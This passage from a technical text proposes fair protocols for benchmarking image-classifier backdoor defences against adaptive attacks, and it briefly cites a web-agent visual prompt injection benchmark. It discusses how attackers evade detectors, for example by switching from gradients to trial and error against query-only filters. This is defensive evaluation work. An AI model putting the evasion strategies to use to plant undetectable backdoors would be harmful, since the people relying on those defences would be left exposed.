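Researchers usually design an adaptive attack only for the defence they are proposing and test its rivals with standard attacks. The new defence can then look worse than its rivals if the adaptive attack is strong, or more robust than it is if the attack is weak.

Comparing results from different papers doesn't show which defence is more robust. The SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC teams each tested their own defence against adaptive attacks, which did far more damage to SCALE-UP. IBD-PSC may be the better defence, or its team may have built a weaker attack.

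*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a more even approach in the related field of security for AI agents that browse the web. The attacker knows how each defence works but can't see its weights or gradients. The attacker has up to ten rounds to refine the attack and can't carry information from one defence to the next.

Backdoor testers could adopt the same principle, although each round may require training a new model. They could give attackers the same computing time and the same number of trial models and working days for each defence. Several teams should attack the defences in different orders, because people get better with practice. Every team should know each defence's code and settings, but not its random choices or the defender's private clean images.

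Both families of defence must also face attackers with the same powers. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed one attack for an attacker who can only poison data and another for an attacker who controls training. After their repair, the data-poisoning attack still had an ASR of at least 35%, but their detector could easily find it. The training-control attack kept an ASR of at least 75%, and the detector's AUROC against it was at most 0.66. If one defence were tested against the first attack and another against the second, the difference in their results would partly reflect the attackers' powers.

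Even if attackers put equal effort into both families, the type of attack can favour one. An attacker can often use gradients to train a backdoor against a white-box defence. Gradients may not work against a query-only filter that counts label changes, because a small change to the model often leaves the count the same. The filter might then look robust only because the attacker used the wrong method. Attackers should therefore be free to use trial and error as well as gradients.

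An attack should count only if it still works without the defence, for example with an ASR of at least 80% and clean accuracy within two percentage points of a clean model's. Testers should then run every adapted attack against every defence, since a backdoor that evades one may be easier for another to catch. Both the average and the worst result for each defence are useful.

### A protocol for comparing the two families

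The tester should start with the situation in which someone would use the defence. Suppose a company plans to use an image classifier from an outside developer. The tester records whether the company will have the model file or only an API, how many clean images and how much computing time it will have, and what share of clean inputs it can tolerate rejecting. They also state whether the attacker can only poison the data or controls the training. For a model-level detector, the tester must also specify what the company will do with a flagged model.

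The tester then groups the defences by access and compares them within each group. One group gets only labels, another also gets probabilities, and a third gets the model file. Query-only methods can also enter the third group. Every defence in a group gets the same clean images, computing limit and number of tuning trials. The tester scores them all by how often attacks still succeed and how often the model answers correctly on clean inputs.

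A test of this kind might look like this:

| Part of the test | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3 | Traffic signs, CIFAR-100, 100 classes from ImageNet |
| Architectures | 3 | ResNet-18, a convolutional network without batch normalisation, a vision transformer |
| Attacks | 6 | Small patch, blended picture, warp, input-specific pattern, clean-label attack, trigger that works only on some classes |
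| Poisoning rates | 2 per attack | One for a moderate ASR and one for a high ASR |
| Seeds | 5 per attack | New seeds for each dataset, architecture and attack |
| Hidden backdoored models | 540 | Every combination of the above |
| Hidden clean models | 270 | One twin for each pair of poisoning rates |
| Development models | 72 | Half clean, half with patch or blended triggers |

Developers would tune their defences on the 72 development models, fix the settings and submit once for testing on the 810 hidden models. Four of the six attacks would be absent from the development models, so the test would show whether the settings work on unfamiliar triggers. TrojAI allowed repeated submissions, so developers could use their scores on the hidden models to improve their methods. A single submission would prevent this.

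If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of the 270 clean models, its underlying false positive rate would be roughly 3–8%. Each combination of dataset and architecture would have only 30 clean models, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 10%. The test would therefore be better at comparing overall performance than at certifying a defence for one architecture.

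Testing eight defences would take 6,480 runs, more than twice as many as in the study by Abad and colleagues, not counting runs with extra clean-data budgets. A smaller team could use two datasets and two architectures, which would require 360 hidden models and 2,880 runs. In the adaptive part, attackers could have 20 trial models for each defence and then submit five final models against it on each of two architectures. With eight defences, that adds 160 trial models and 80 final ones.

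The same models can then show how much each extra resource helps. Let $S$ be the resources a defender already has and $r$ the one they might add. $D_S$ is the defence that did best on the development models using only the resources in $S$, and $U$ is its score on the hidden models. The value of the extra resource is

$$V(r\mid S)=U(D_{S\cup\{r\}})-U(D_S)$$

Choosing the best defence on the development models matters because more access usually means more methods to choose from. Picking the winner on the hidden models would give the group with more methods more chances to win by luck. $V$ can be negative if the extra resource leads the defender to choose a method that does worse on new attacks.

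Suppose the score is the percentage of attacks stopped while losing no more than 1% of correct answers on clean inputs, and the results are:

| | No clean data | 1,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 62 | 71 |
| Model file | 64 | 83 |

A white-box defence with clean data outperforms a query-only defence without it by 21 points, but comparing only these two would overstate the benefit of having the weights. In the full table, the weights add 12 points with clean data and only two without it. A company with no clean images would gain little by negotiating for the weights, and would do better to collect some images first.

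Even this comparison changes both the method and the access. To isolate the effect of access, the tester can keep the method the same and only give it better information about the model. AEVA is a good candidate because it estimates gradients from labels. Replacing those estimates with the model's real gradients, and changing nothing else, would show how much accuracy the defender loses by having only query access.
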